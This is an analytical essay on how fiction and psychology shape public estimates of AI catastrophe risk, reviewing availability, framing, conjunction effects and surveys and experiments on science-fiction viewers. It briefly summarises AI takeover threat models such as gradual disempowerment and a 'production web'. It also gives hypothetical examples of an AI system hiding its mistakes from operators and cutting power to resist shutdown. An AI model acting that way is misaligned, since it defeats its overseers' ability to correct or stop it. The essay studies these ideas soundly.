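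Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the world also recovered from the pandemic, so the example partly supports the objection. She answers the complaint that nobody could track so many interacting harms by saying that the complexity is realistic and calling for better monitoring. That is reasonable as a research plan, but it leaves open where the dangerous thresholds are.

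Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the gradual accounts leave out politics. He says that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes feedback that makes things worse and ignores feedback that would slow things down, so that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He finds this implausible because people have often fought over new technologies and changed their course. The criticism is a little too strong, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They argue that AI would weaken it, because strikes lose their force when employers don't need workers. In Critch's scenario, people appeal to their governments to shut the production web down, but the governments find that they would have to fight a civil war to do it. The two sides actually disagree about whether the opposition would come early enough to win.

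Jedlička also reaches a conclusion directly relevant to fiction, that people respond to a technology as they understand it, even if they misunderstand it, and that their response has real effects. For example, customers who wrongly believe that their bank is about to fail can ruin it by all withdrawing their money at once. He expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could be enough to set off serious social conflict, possibly before any such AI exists.

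## How a story can change a judgement of risk

Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so people have to judge how likely one is from other things, and a film is often the most vivid of these. Psychologists and communication researchers have proposed several ways a story could affect this judgement. Their explanations differ on whether a story changes the probability a person would give, the fear the person feels, or the question the person is trying to answer. Most of their research concerns crime, disease and nuclear power rather than AI.

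### What comes to mind easily

Availability is the tendency to judge an event more likely when examples of it come to mind easily. Tversky and Kahneman argued in *Availability* (1973) that this shortcut often works, because common things tend to be easier to recall than rare ones, but that it also leads to systematic mistakes. In one test, they asked people whether letters such as K appear more often at the start of an English word or in third place. Most people said at the start. The letters in the test actually appear more often in third place, but it is much easier to think of words that begin with K than of words like "ask".

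Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) applied the idea to danger in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asking students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, how often people die of 41 causes. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also exaggerated how often some causes killed compared with others that killed just as many. A later essay, also called *Availability*, gives two examples. People thought that accidents killed about as many as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many, and that homicide was more common than suicide, when suicide was twice as common. Lichtenstein and colleagues traced such errors to how often people hear about a cause of death, how memorable it is and how easily they can imagine it. Instructing people to avoid these biases didn't help.

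These errors are easy to exaggerate. A contributor to the discussion thread *[SEQ RERUN] Availability* points out that people were mostly bad at picking the more common of two causes of death only when it was less than twice as common, and that larger mistakes were a minority. One such mistake was thinking that tornadoes killed more Americans than asthma, which killed about twenty times as many.

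People's estimates also depended heavily on how the researchers asked. Before the task, the researchers told people the yearly death toll from either car accidents or electrocution. An online copy of the results, richarddmorey's *Rip of Lichtenstein et al 1978's table 5*, includes botulism, which killed about 2 Americans a year. People who had heard the figure for car accidents estimated 379 botulism deaths on average, while those who had heard the much smaller figure for electrocution estimated 88. If a survey found that people gave AI catastrophe a 10 per cent chance, that number might depend a good deal on how the question was worded.

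There have been no AI catastrophes for people to remember, but people can imagine one. In *Judgement under uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) extended availability to imagined scenarios, which people use to judge whether a development is plausible. A film provides such a scenario, with pictures. If availability works this way, people who have seen *The Terminator* should think a machine uprising is more likely than people who haven't. They should also underestimate the risk of slow failures like Critch's production web, which hardly anyone has seen on screen.

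The argument is weakest where it extends findings about news to fiction. A newspaper that reports many murders and few suicides gives its readers a distorted sample, but every murder in it happened. Filmgoers know that nobody died, and the research on causes of death can't show how well they allow for that. People's errors about causes of death may also have another explanation. The economist Hakes describes earlier work in which people's beliefs about these causes depended strongly on how many years of life each cause takes and how relevant it was to their own age group. Perhaps people were partly answering a different but sensible question, about which deaths matter most to them.

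### Absorption and long exposure

Absorption in a story, called narrative transportation, can make the story's claims more persuasive. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock reported four experiments on it in 2000. In some of them, people read a story about a psychiatric patient who stabs a young girl to death at a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed agreed more with beliefs that fitted the story, such as the belief that psychiatric patients should have less freedom outside hospital. They also noticed fewer passages that seemed false. Whether the researchers presented the story as fact or fiction made little difference.

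A story can change people's views because those who follow it with their full attention and feelings have little attention left for arguing with it. One objection is that people may get absorbed in stories they already agree with. Green and Brock partly answered this by giving some readers instructions that kept them from becoming absorbed, and those readers agreed with the story less.

It is harder to say which beliefs viewers would take from a film about AI. Someone absorbed in the chase in *The Terminator* might leave feeling that machines are merciless, but with no new opinion on whether an army should automate its defences. Someone absorbed in *Her* would presumably leave thinking better of machines.

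Cultivation theory holds that long exposure to a medium or genre shifts people's beliefs towards the world it portrays, whereas transportation, or absorption in a story, can happen in one evening. George Gerbner, an American communication researcher, developed the theory to explain the effects of television. He argued that no single programme matters much, because viewers see the same kinds of event repeatedly over many years. In his surveys, people who watched a lot of television gave higher estimates of their chances of encountering violence than people who watched little.

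Gerbner studied television as a whole, while later researchers looked at particular genres. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) cites work suggesting that genre viewing can have stronger effects than total viewing. Looking at genres makes more sense for AI, because a person can watch a lot of television that never depicts it.

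Heavy viewers also differ from light viewers in other ways. Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald reported in 1979 that people in high-crime parts of Toronto watched more television and were more afraid of crime. When they compared people in the same kind of neighbourhood, most of the link between viewing and fear disappeared. Science fiction fans may similarly have liked technology before they saw a science fiction film. Researchers also need to know what the genre mostly portrays to predict the direction of the effect. Brewer and colleagues note that the studies suggesting menacing AIs overshadow helpful ones did not analyse the portrayals systematically.

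### Framing, dread and distance

A story could also change what people think the problem is without changing how likely they think it is. Communication researchers call this framing. Brewer and colleagues use the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani's definition of a frame as "a central organizing idea or story line" that gives events their meaning. Two frames are common in public discussion of AI: social progress, in which AI is a way to solve problems and improve life, and Pandora's box, in which its effects will get out of control. Skynet is a classic example of the second. People use a frame more readily if they have met it often or recently.

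A frame also suggests a remedy. People who picture a rogue AI as an enemy army will probably ask about weapons and off switches, while people who think of "Autofac" may ask who set the delivery targets and who can change them. But a frame doesn't determine anyone's opinion. A frame that emphasises public accountability, for example, can support either funding AI research for national security or banning the government from using facial recognition. Frames also compete. In the 2020 news coverage of AI that Brewer's team examined, 55 per cent used the social progress frame and 33 per cent used the Pandora's box frame, so a frightened filmgoer who read the news would have seen the hopeful frame more often.

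Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists who worked on the study of causes of death, also investigated why people fear some technologies much more than their death tolls would suggest. He and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on many qualities, and found that two factors, dread and unknown risk, accounted for most of the differences. Hazards score high on dread if they seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly, and high on unknown risk if they are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted it regulated.

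Skynet would score very high on dread. The slow half of Christiano's story would probably score high on unknown risk but low on dread. So films about uprisings might increase the demand for regulation but direct it at the wrong kind of failure. This is only an inference, because Slovic measured how people saw hazards, not where they got their impressions, and people who feared nuclear power could draw on Hiroshima as well as films.

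Psychological distance is how far away an event seems from oneself, here and now. In the theory of the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, an event can be distant because it is far off in time or space, happens to people unlike oneself, or is hypothetical. People think of distant events in abstract terms and of near ones in concrete detail, and this difference may affect how likely an event seems. Cheryl Wakslak and Trope reported in 2009 that people judged events to be less probable after thinking in abstract terms than after thinking in concrete ones.

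A film makes AI catastrophe concrete by showing streets, faces and, in *Terminator 2*, a date only six years after the film came out. These details should make the danger seem nearer and more likely. But the film is also about fictional people and a machine from the future, which should make the danger seem further away. Trope and Liberman's theory could therefore explain either result, unless researchers vary the setting and the amount of detail separately.

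### Good-story bias

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) uses a version of the availability argument to advise readers on correcting their own estimates. If films, television and novels shape their sense of which futures are realistic, then futures that make good stories will seem more familiar than they should, and readers should suspect that they overestimate them. Sudden human extinction, without warning and without another civilisation replacing humanity, wouldn't be much fun to watch, but Bostrom thought it might be much more likely than a war in which human heroes beat an army of robots.

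Bostrom concluded that people who believe in this bias should raise their probabilities for boring scenarios and lower them for dramatic ones. The total probability they give to existential catastrophe might even go up.

Correcting for good-story bias, as Bostrom proposes, would make an uprising like the one in *The Terminator* seem less probable, but it isn't a reason to dismiss AI takeover altogether. An uprising makes a good story because the fight is long and humans might win. A takeover that nobody gets to resist, like the one Yudkowsky and Soares expect, is boring in Bostrom's sense, and so is a slow decline with no villain. The correction would make both of these seem more probable.

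Bostrom gave no way to calculate the size of the correction, and it would be easy to correct too much, because a film about a disaster doesn't make the disaster less likely. He was also cautious about the evidence. One recent study had found that people overestimated many everyday risks to their own health, while another had found that the data were consistent with the public estimating risks rationally. He warned that even firm evidence of bias about personal risks might not apply to judgements about human extinction.

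### Fiction as evidence

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, thought that correcting for good stories was not enough. The fallacy is drawing conclusions about the real world from fiction. LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence* traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003. He argued that a story can't be a proper forecast, because a forecast spreads probability over many outcomes and an author has to choose one. To show how odd a proper forecast would look as fiction, he wrote a parody in which a man boards an alien spacecraft with a weapon in his hand that is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent.

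He wrote that more than half the time, people first responded to the subject of advanced AI by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He didn't think they believed the films, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date *Terminator 2* gives for Skynet's nuclear war. But they cited that war as a precedent that could repeat itself, as if it had really happened on another planet.

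Yudkowsky once caught himself doing something similar. He was arguing about whether linking brains to computers would make people more intelligent, and someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had such a link and didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the man had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending a fictional character's abilities.

Yudkowsky thought much of the damage happened before anyone weighed any evidence. There are so many possible futures that most of the evidence is needed just to find the few that deserve attention. He measured evidence in bits, each of which halves the remaining possibilities. In his illustration, it would take about 98 bits to make a future as specific as *The Matrix* worth considering, and only a few more to make it nearly certain. Someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix*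 is considering it without those 98 bits. The question also frames the subject as a war between people and machines, so people discuss who would win instead of what kinds of mind engineers might build.

Yudkowsky supports these claims with reasoning and anecdote, and he reports no experiments on filmgoers. He allows that an author's choices can be some evidence of what the author thinks, although the author may have made them for other reasons. A story can also contain an argument that doesn't depend on the plot. The instrumental convergence thesis is one example, and it would be a mistake to count Skynet's resistance to being switched off as evidence for or against it.

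### Why a detailed plot seems likelier than it is

Each detail that an author adds makes a story easier to picture and, at the same time, less likely to come true exactly as written. The conjunction rule of probability puts this precisely:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

A story may seem more likely when it gives a reason for what happens, even though adding a detail can't make it more probable. Suppose that in 20 of 1,000 possible versions of next year, an AI system cuts off a city's electricity. In some of the 20, the system is trying to stop its operators from shutting it down, but in others the cause is a faulty sensor or a bad software update. A blackout in which the system is resisting shutdown therefore happens in at most 20 versions, and probably in far fewer.

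Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1983 that people can judge a detailed forecast more likely than a general one that includes it. They asked one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that deadly. The second group gave higher probabilities, although any flood in California is also a flood in North America.

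The effect grows with the number of steps. In an invented story, a delivery company lets an AI system run its warehouses, the system learns to hide its mistakes, rival companies copy it, regulators do nothing, and nobody can shut the network down. If each step is 50 per cent likely given the ones before it, the probability of the whole story is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03125, or about 3 per cent. A reader who judged each step 50 per cent likely could easily judge the whole story 50 per cent likely too.

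The danger itself may be greater than 3 per cent, because something similar could happen in many other ways. Suppose there are ten such stories, each with the same probability, and no two of them can both come true. The probability that one of them will is 10 × 0.03125, or about 31 per cent. A sceptic who rightly calls each story far-fetched could therefore still be wrong to dismiss them all. Bostrom describes a direct way of estimating humanity's chances that uses the same addition. It assigns a probability to each way that things could go wrong, adds these up and subtracts the total from one.

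Simple addition works only if no two of the stories can both come true. If they were independent, the probability of at least one coming true would be 1 − (1 − 0.03125)¹⁰, or about 27 per cent, which is close to the 31 per cent that addition gives. A shared step matters much more. Suppose that all ten stories begin with people handing vital services over to AI, and a sceptic shows that this is 5 per cent likely, not 50. The probability of each story falls to about 0.3 per cent, and the probability of at least one falls to about 3 per cent. A good argument against a whole class of dangers therefore has to attack something they have in common, not just the plot of one story such as *The Terminator*.

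### Audiences who know it is fiction

Most of these explanations assume that people don't fully allow for a story being made up. The media researcher Jenny Kitzinger doubts that the evidence supports this. In *Questioning the sci-fi alibi* (2010), she examined how scientists and policy-makers blamed science fiction for public resistance to new technology, then reviewed the research on fiction's influence. She found no strong evidence for many of their claims. She called the accusation an alibi because it often served to dismiss people's concerns as groundless and emotional.

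She had already studied how audiences talk about fiction. Hughes and Kitzinger (2008), in *Science fiction fears?*, report on 20 focus groups with 133 people in England and Wales, who discussed genetically modified (GM) crops, stem cells and cloning, and nanotechnology. The participants named more than 40 books and films, but often used them as shorthand or as jokes. One woman said the phrase "Franken foods" always made her laugh because it made her picture monster carrots chasing people down the street. Another participant said a film wouldn't be a hit if all its clones turned out to be nice, which is roughly Bostrom's point about good stories.

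When participants did take a fictional danger seriously, they usually justified their concern with real events, such as the thalidomide scandal, mad cow disease or the atomic bomb. They found the hopeful side of science fiction easier to believe, often because *Star Trek* had shown something like a mobile phone before real ones existed. Only one group clearly confused fact with fiction. Its members had never heard of stem cell research and took their whole idea of human cloning from films.

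The participants associated nanotechnology with fiction more than they did the other topics, and nanotechnology worried them least. They could think of hardly any fiction about GM crops, which worried them most. Their reasons for worrying about GM crops included distrust of the companies behind GM, earlier food scares and the feeling that nobody had consulted them.

This is good evidence that science fiction doesn't always make people afraid. It is weaker evidence against availability or cultivation, because much of the nanotechnology fiction people remembered was about medical marvels, and both theories would then predict hope. Three technologies are also too few to separate the effect of fiction from other influences, such as people eating GM food. And people in a group discussion may not want to admit that a film frightened them. Hughes and Kitzinger warn against taking such denials at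 face value, because people often say they don't believe the newspapers and then rely on them in an argument.

Fiction might still do harm even if people could discount it completely. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) distinguish between what people expect and what they can imagine. Someone who doesn't believe any film's predictions may still have only films to draw on when picturing the future.

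### How to tell the explanations apart

Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about whose views a film changes, in what way and for how long.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | The effect fades as people forget the film, and shrinks if they first picture several other AI futures | People who remember the film vividly give the same probabilities as people who have forgotten it |
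| Transportation | The most absorbed viewers change their views most | A dry summary of the plot has as much effect as the film |
| Cultivation | Habitual viewers differ from otherwise similar people, and one more film changes little | The difference disappears when researchers allow for an existing interest in technology |
| Framing | People favour different remedies but give the same probabilities | People favour the same remedies after a film about an uprising and one about a slow failure |
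| Dread | People want stricter rules without thinking a catastrophe is likelier | Frightening films leave people's wish for regulation unchanged |
| Psychological distance | A story has more effect when it takes place next year in the viewer's own city | The time and place make no difference |
| Knowing discounting | The effect disappears when people remember that the story is fiction | People who call the film nonsense still give higher probabilities than people who haven't seen it |

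Green and Brock found that labelling a story as fiction made little difference, which is evidence against the simplest form of discounting. But their story, about a murder at a shopping mall, was realistic. Viewers have many more reasons to doubt a film about a time-travelling cyborg, so the finding may not apply to such films.

A useful experiment would randomly assign people to watch a film about an AI catastrophe, read a summary of its plot or watch an unrelated film. Researchers would question them that evening and again a month later, asking separately how likely they think a catastrophe is, how much they fear it and which remedies they prefer. Asking only how worried people are about AI can't show whether the film made a catastrophe seem more likely or just more frightening.

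## Whether science fiction makes people more afraid of AI

Researchers have found little sign that science fiction makes the average person more afraid of AI. They have found that some groups of fans are more opposed to AI, and that people who know of menacing film robots are more likely to expect real ones to turn on people. But most of this evidence comes from surveys, which can't easily show whether films changed people's views or people chose films that suited their views. Experiments are better at showing cause and effect, but several used pictures, short clips or a gentle comedy, which are poor substitutes for a film like *The Terminator*.

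### Killer robots and their fans

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person making the decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons complain that the phrase scares the public by reminding them of films. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested this complaint in a survey experiment published in 2018 and summarised on the political science site Good Authority.

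Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and which of a list of hit films and series they had seen, several of which featured killer robots. They varied the wording to check whether people disliked the weapons more when they were called "killer robots". Half the sample answered the film questions first, which would have put the films in their minds before they gave an opinion about the weapons, an effect psychologists call priming.

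Neither the name nor the priming made a significant difference overall. In Carpenter's earlier polling, support for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants the weapons banned, was also the same whether the question used the campaign's name or a neutral description. When people explained their fears in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical reasons for not letting machines decide whom to kill.

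People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more opposed still if they had answered the film questions first. This was true only of the most dedicated fans. Young and Carpenter conclude that science fiction affects viewers' political opinions only if they are deeply immersed in the genre, and that a passing acquaintance with the *Terminator* films is not enough.

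Comparing fans with other people gives only weak evidence for that conclusion, because whatever made people fans may also have made them dislike the weapons. But Young and Carpenter controlled which people saw the film questions first, so if priming strengthened the fans' opposition, the reminder of the films was probably the cause. Dedicated fans were a small part of the sample, however, and results from small subgroups often disappear when someone repeats the study.

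The lack of an effect on everyone else in Young and Carpenter's study is good evidence that campaigners can't frighten the public much just by saying "killer robots". It is much weaker evidence about what the films did to people when they first saw them. A list of film titles is very little exposure to science fiction. Someone who has known about the Terminator for thirty years may also already think of it whenever weapons and computers come up, in which case a reminder would change nothing.

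In a 2021 experiment described by Brewer and colleagues, James Bingaman and colleagues tested how descriptions and pictures affect support for AI. Participants received a description of AI as either social progress or a Pandora's box, along with images of either menacing examples from science fiction, such as Skynet and the *Avengers* villain Ultron, or harmless helper robots. Support for AI was highest among people who received the hopeful description with the harmless robots and lowest among those who received the frightening description with the villains.

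Bingaman's team suspected that the images worked by reinforcing the text, since a picture of Ultron helps a reader understand a warning about runaway technology. If so, a film villain may matter most when someone is already arguing against AI. But a still picture has no plot to get absorbed in, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of watching a film.

### What regular viewers think of AI

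The best survey on the subject is by Brewer and colleagues, because they questioned the same people twice. They interviewed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. To measure support for AI, they asked people about its development, public funding for AI research and a complete ban on AI, and averaged the answers on a scale from 0 to 4.

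The researchers also asked people for the first thing that came to mind about artificial intelligence. About 11 per cent mentioned science fiction. Only 35 of the 1,936 people (less than 2 per cent) named the Terminator or Skynet, while 554 mentioned robots in general. Another 13 per cent gave a Pandora's box answer, such as machines taking over, surveillance or job losses. People who gave a Pandora's box answer supported AI less, by about a quarter of a point after the researchers allowed for other differences, while those who mentioned science fiction supported it about as much as everyone else did. This suggests that people often name a film just to show that they know what AI is.

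Watching science fiction regularly didn't make people more likely to give a Pandora's box answer, nor did it predict how their support for AI changed between March and the autumn. Each step up the viewing scale (from a few times a month to a few times a week, for example) went with a change of 0.02 points, with a standard error of 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The scale has three steps from people who hardly ever watch science fiction to people who watch it nearly every day. Within two standard errors of the estimate, the daily viewers' support could have fallen by about 0.1 points relative to people who hardly ever watch, or risen by about 0.2. A large fall caused by viewing would be hard to reconcile with this range. For comparison, people who followed technology news nearly every day became about 0.3 points more favourable than people who hardly followed it.

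Viewing did matter in combination with other habits. Brewer's team estimated people's support in the autumn from their habits in March:

| Other habit | Support among people who don't watch science fiction | Support among regular viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't follow technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follows technology news regularly | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Never talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
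| Talks about technology regularly | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Science fiction fans who followed the news were unusually keen on AI, while those who talked about technology with friends and family were unusually hostile to it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that mostly hopeful news stories made the friendly machines in films seem realistic and the villains far-fetched. Conversations may have had the opposite effect because people enjoy talking about murderous computers more than helpful ones.

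Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers had predicted only the first pattern and had left open whether talking would make fans more or less favourable. The gap of nearly a full point between fans who never talk about technology and fans who regularly do is also less impressive than it looks, because it compares people at the extremes. Together with a third combination, of talking and following the news, these patterns raised the share of the differences between people that the model explained from 48.5 to 49.3 per cent. Brewer and colleagues warn against making too much of these results.

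Science fiction fans tend to be enthusiastic about other technologies. In February 2024, researchers surveyed 1,015 American adults about two technologies that exist only in stories: uploading a human mind to a computer, and transforming other planets so that people could live on them. People who watched more science fiction were more in favour of both. Support for mind uploading, measured from 0 to 4, was about 0.3 points higher for each step up the viewing scale, so daily viewers were almost a full point more favourable than people who rarely watched.

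This result is surprising if viewers simply absorb a story's warning. *Black Mirror* has shown mind uploading as a happy afterlife, but also uploaded people as slaves and as victims of endless electrocution. Perhaps even a horrible story makes a technology seem exciting, or perhaps people who like the idea of uploading their minds watch a lot of science fiction. The survey was done only once, so it can't show which explanation is right. It also asked about support and about whether people would develop the technologies, not about danger.

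The clearest evidence linking science fiction to fear comes from research on robots. In *Great Expectations*, Horstmann and Krämer (2019) surveyed 433 people online about their experience of real and fictional robots. Participants said which of 16 films and series they had seen and which of 25 robot characters they remembered. Horstmann and Krämer analysed participants' ratings of the characters statistically and identified nine that people generally saw as bad, including HAL 9000, Ultron and the machines from *The Matrix*, and eight that they saw as good, such as R2-D2 and WALL-E.

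People who knew more of the bad robots agreed more with statements such as "Robots will try to free themselves from humans." Each additional bad robot was associated with a rise of about 0.08 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Someone who knew all nine would score about 0.7 points higher than someone who knew none, a difference of nearly one standard deviation. But the average score was 2.62, slightly on the side of disagreement, and knowledge of robots and contact with them explained only 5 per cent of the differences in people's scores.

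Horstmann and Krämer also measured general anxiety about robots, with statements such as "I don't know why, but humanoid robots scare me." Knowing more bad robots from fiction made no significant difference to this anxiety. How much people liked technology mattered far more. But people who knew more of these robots were somewhat more likely to expect a revolt, so researchers have good reason to measure beliefs and feelings separately.

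There are reasons to be careful with this result. The participants were mostly young, highly educated Europeans recruited online. Horstmann and Krämer first tested a more elaborate model of what makes people fear robots, but rejected it because it fitted the data badly. The finding about bad robots comes from the simpler analysis they did next. They also wrote their statements about the robot threat to match common science fiction plots, so people who knew those plots may have agreed more easily because the statements were familiar.

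Nader and colleagues (2022) used focus groups and an online survey to ask Americans whether entertainment portrays AI realistically. Those who thought it did were more likely to imagine AI as an emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than as something that takes jobs or spies on people. This could be because films direct attention to the wrong danger, but it could equally be because people who already expected killer robots judged the films to be realistic. Either way, most people in the survey were optimistic about AI.

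### Why comparing viewers can't settle it

All of these surveys compare people who chose what to watch. Someone who already worries about machines may enjoy films that take the worry seriously, and may remember HAL better than R2-D2. Someone who loves gadgets may watch every science fiction film that comes out and not be worried by any of them. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they measure. Brewer's team adjusted for age, education, politics, reliance on technology and much else.

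Such differences can hide a real effect as well as create a false one. Suppose that fans, because they like technology, would support AI 0.3 points more than other people if they had never seen a film, and that films reduce their support by 0.3 points. A survey would then find no difference between fans and everyone else, even though films had the effect their critics fear.

Questioning the same people twice helps rule out some other explanations, because a liking for technology that people already had in March can't by itself explain a change in their attitude to AI between March and the autumn. But it only captures changes that happen between the two interviews. Brewer and colleagues tested whether people's viewing habits predicted a change over about six months in 2020, and the average participant was 49. If *The Terminator* had turned somebody against AI in 1984, that would already be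 part of their attitude in the first interview, and the second would show no change.

Researchers also have hardly anyone to use as a comparison group, because almost everybody has come across these stories. Horstmann and Krämer's participants had seen an average of seven of the 16 films and series. Even people who have seen none of them know the characters from jokes, memes and news pictures.

This could conceal a large effect. Suppose, for example, that people who had never encountered a story about evil machines would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent. The first such story raises their estimate to 15 per cent, and later ones add nothing. If 95 per cent of people have encountered at least one, the average estimate is 0.95 × 15 + 0.05 × 5 = 14.5 per cent, almost three times what it would be without fiction. But a survey comparing people who have seen five such films with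 people who have seen fifty would find an estimate of 15 per cent in both groups, and the researchers would report no effect.

Nobody knows whether science fiction affects people's fear of AI just once, early on. A lack of difference between heavy and light viewers is evidence against the steady build-up of fear that cultivation theory predicts, but not against an early, one-time effect.

Asking people what influenced them doesn't settle the question either. Horstmann and Krämer cite an earlier survey in which nearly everyone knew robots from films or media coverage, and most of them believed this had shaped their opinion. But in Young and Carpenter's survey, hardly anyone gave science fiction as a reason for their fears. The surveys asked different questions, which may fully explain the different answers, but people also have limited insight into where their opinions came from.

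### What happens when people watch something

An experiment avoids the problem that people choose which films they watch. If researchers assign people to films at random, the groups should differ at first only by chance, so a later difference too large to be chance must come from the films.

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned students to watch one of two complete science fiction films from 2012. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia makes friends with his care robot. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which has nothing to do with robots, is about a man who claims to have built a time machine. The students answered questions immediately after the film and again about two weeks later. The final sample was 56 students, after the researchers excluded those who missed the follow-up or already knew one of the films.

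People who had watched *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of what a care robot could do, by a full point on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large two weeks later. But they were not significantly more willing to use such a robot themselves or get one for a relative. The difference in willingness was 0.16 points at first and 0.12 points two weeks later, with a standard error of about 0.25 both times.

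An experiment of this size could easily miss a real effect. With a standard error of 0.25, the true difference in willingness would have to be about 0.7 points for the researchers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If a film changed willingness by 0.3 points, which most advertisers would consider a very good result, the experiment would probably not have detected the change.

Appel and his colleagues emphasise an indirect effect instead. The film gave students a clearer idea of the robots, students with a clearer idea felt that the robots fitted better with their values, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. Only the first link comes from random assignment. The other two are correlations between questionnaire answers, so they have the same weakness as the surveys. The researchers also point out that a clearer idea of a technology could put some people off it, which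 might be why the film had no overall effect.

*Robot and Frank* is a kind film, and the experiment didn't measure fear. Appel's team say that a story in which technology is the dangerous result of human arrogance might have had more negative effects. But a single film gave people a picture of a robot that was still just as clear to them two weeks later, and that result carries over to other films. If *The Terminator* has the same effect, viewers may keep a clear picture of a killer machine without becoming more convinced that one is coming.

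The experiment also provides weak evidence against the idea that stories change people's views by absorbing them. Students found the two films equally absorbing, and those who were more absorbed in *Robot and Frank* did not respond to it differently from the rest. The evidence is weak because the experiment included so few students.

Whether a story is realistic may matter more. Appel and colleagues describe experiments by Rapp and colleagues (2014), who put the same information into ordinary and fantastical stories and then tested people's knowledge of the real world. People used information from both kinds of story, but less from the fantastical ones, so readers partly discount what they read in science fiction and fantasy. This helps fill the gap left by Green and Brock's experiments on absorption, which used a realistic story about a murder.

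Experiments on other topics give a rough idea of how much a story can affect people. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction with 971 people in total, most of them students. Some read passages and watched clips from *The Hunger Games*, in which a teenage girl becomes the figurehead of a revolt against a government that makes children fight to the death. Others had no story, and some groups saw different material. Everyone then rated how justified various actions would be against a government that people saw as unjust.

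People who were shown excerpts from *The Hunger Games* rated how justified violent protest is at 27 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 21 for people who were shown nothing. For armed rebellion, the ratings were 27 and 20. The groups did not differ on peaceful civil disobedience, which both thought was mostly justified. The effects are modest but fairly consistent across the three experiments, even though the excerpts were only a few pages and some clips.

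In the third experiment, some students read about and watched real protests in Thailand instead. According to The Critical Flame's *How Dystopian Narratives Can Incite Real-World Radicalism*, these students saw news footage of police using tear gas and water cannons, but were no more willing to justify violence than those who saw nothing. Jones and Paris take this to suggest that people may learn political lessons more readily from an imaginary world than from real events. The evidence is weaker than this suggests. *The Hunger Games* raised the ratings by only about 5 points compared with seeing nothing, which was not statistically significant. The difference from the Thai protests was 6 or 7 points, and only the figure for violent protest was significant. That result used a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass because it checks for an effect in only one direction.

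Jones and Paris found that people exposed to dystopian stories showed no fall in trust in politicians or in their belief that they can influence politics, though many critics assume such stories make people cynical. Viewers seem to have learned specifically that violence against a tyrant can be right, while their view of their own government stayed the same. A film about an AI uprising could similarly make people more willing to approve of destroying a rogue machine without changing their opinion of real AI companies. This is speculation, but it would be simple to test.

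The other useful comparison is *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 disaster film in which climate change brings on a sudden ice age. Like an AI catastrophe film, it exaggerates a danger that many scientists take seriously. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans around the time of its release and found that people who had seen it were more worried about global warming than people who hadn't, and thought several of the possible effects of warming more likely. But viewers had chosen to see the film, so part of the difference may have existed before they saw it. Only about a tenth of adults saw it in cinemas, and public opinion barely changed.

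Thomas Lowe and colleagues surveyed British cinemagoers about *The Day After Tomorrow*. Viewers came out more concerned about climate change but thought extreme events less likely to result from it, perhaps because the film's spectacle was so absurd that it made milder disasters seem absurd too. If films about AI work in the same way, an audience could leave *The Terminator* more anxious about AI but less inclined to believe that it could kill everyone. A survey that measured only anxiety would miss that second effect.

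### An hour of argument

A non-fiction event gives another comparison. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for a further 13 minutes.

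Unlike the studies of films, this one asked attendees to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that nobody did much to restrain AI companies. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, counting each answer as the middle of its range. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range the second time, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

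The change was largest among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimate, none lowered it, and the average rise was 12 points. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. This is roughly what one would expect if people were responding to arguments that were new to some and familiar to others.

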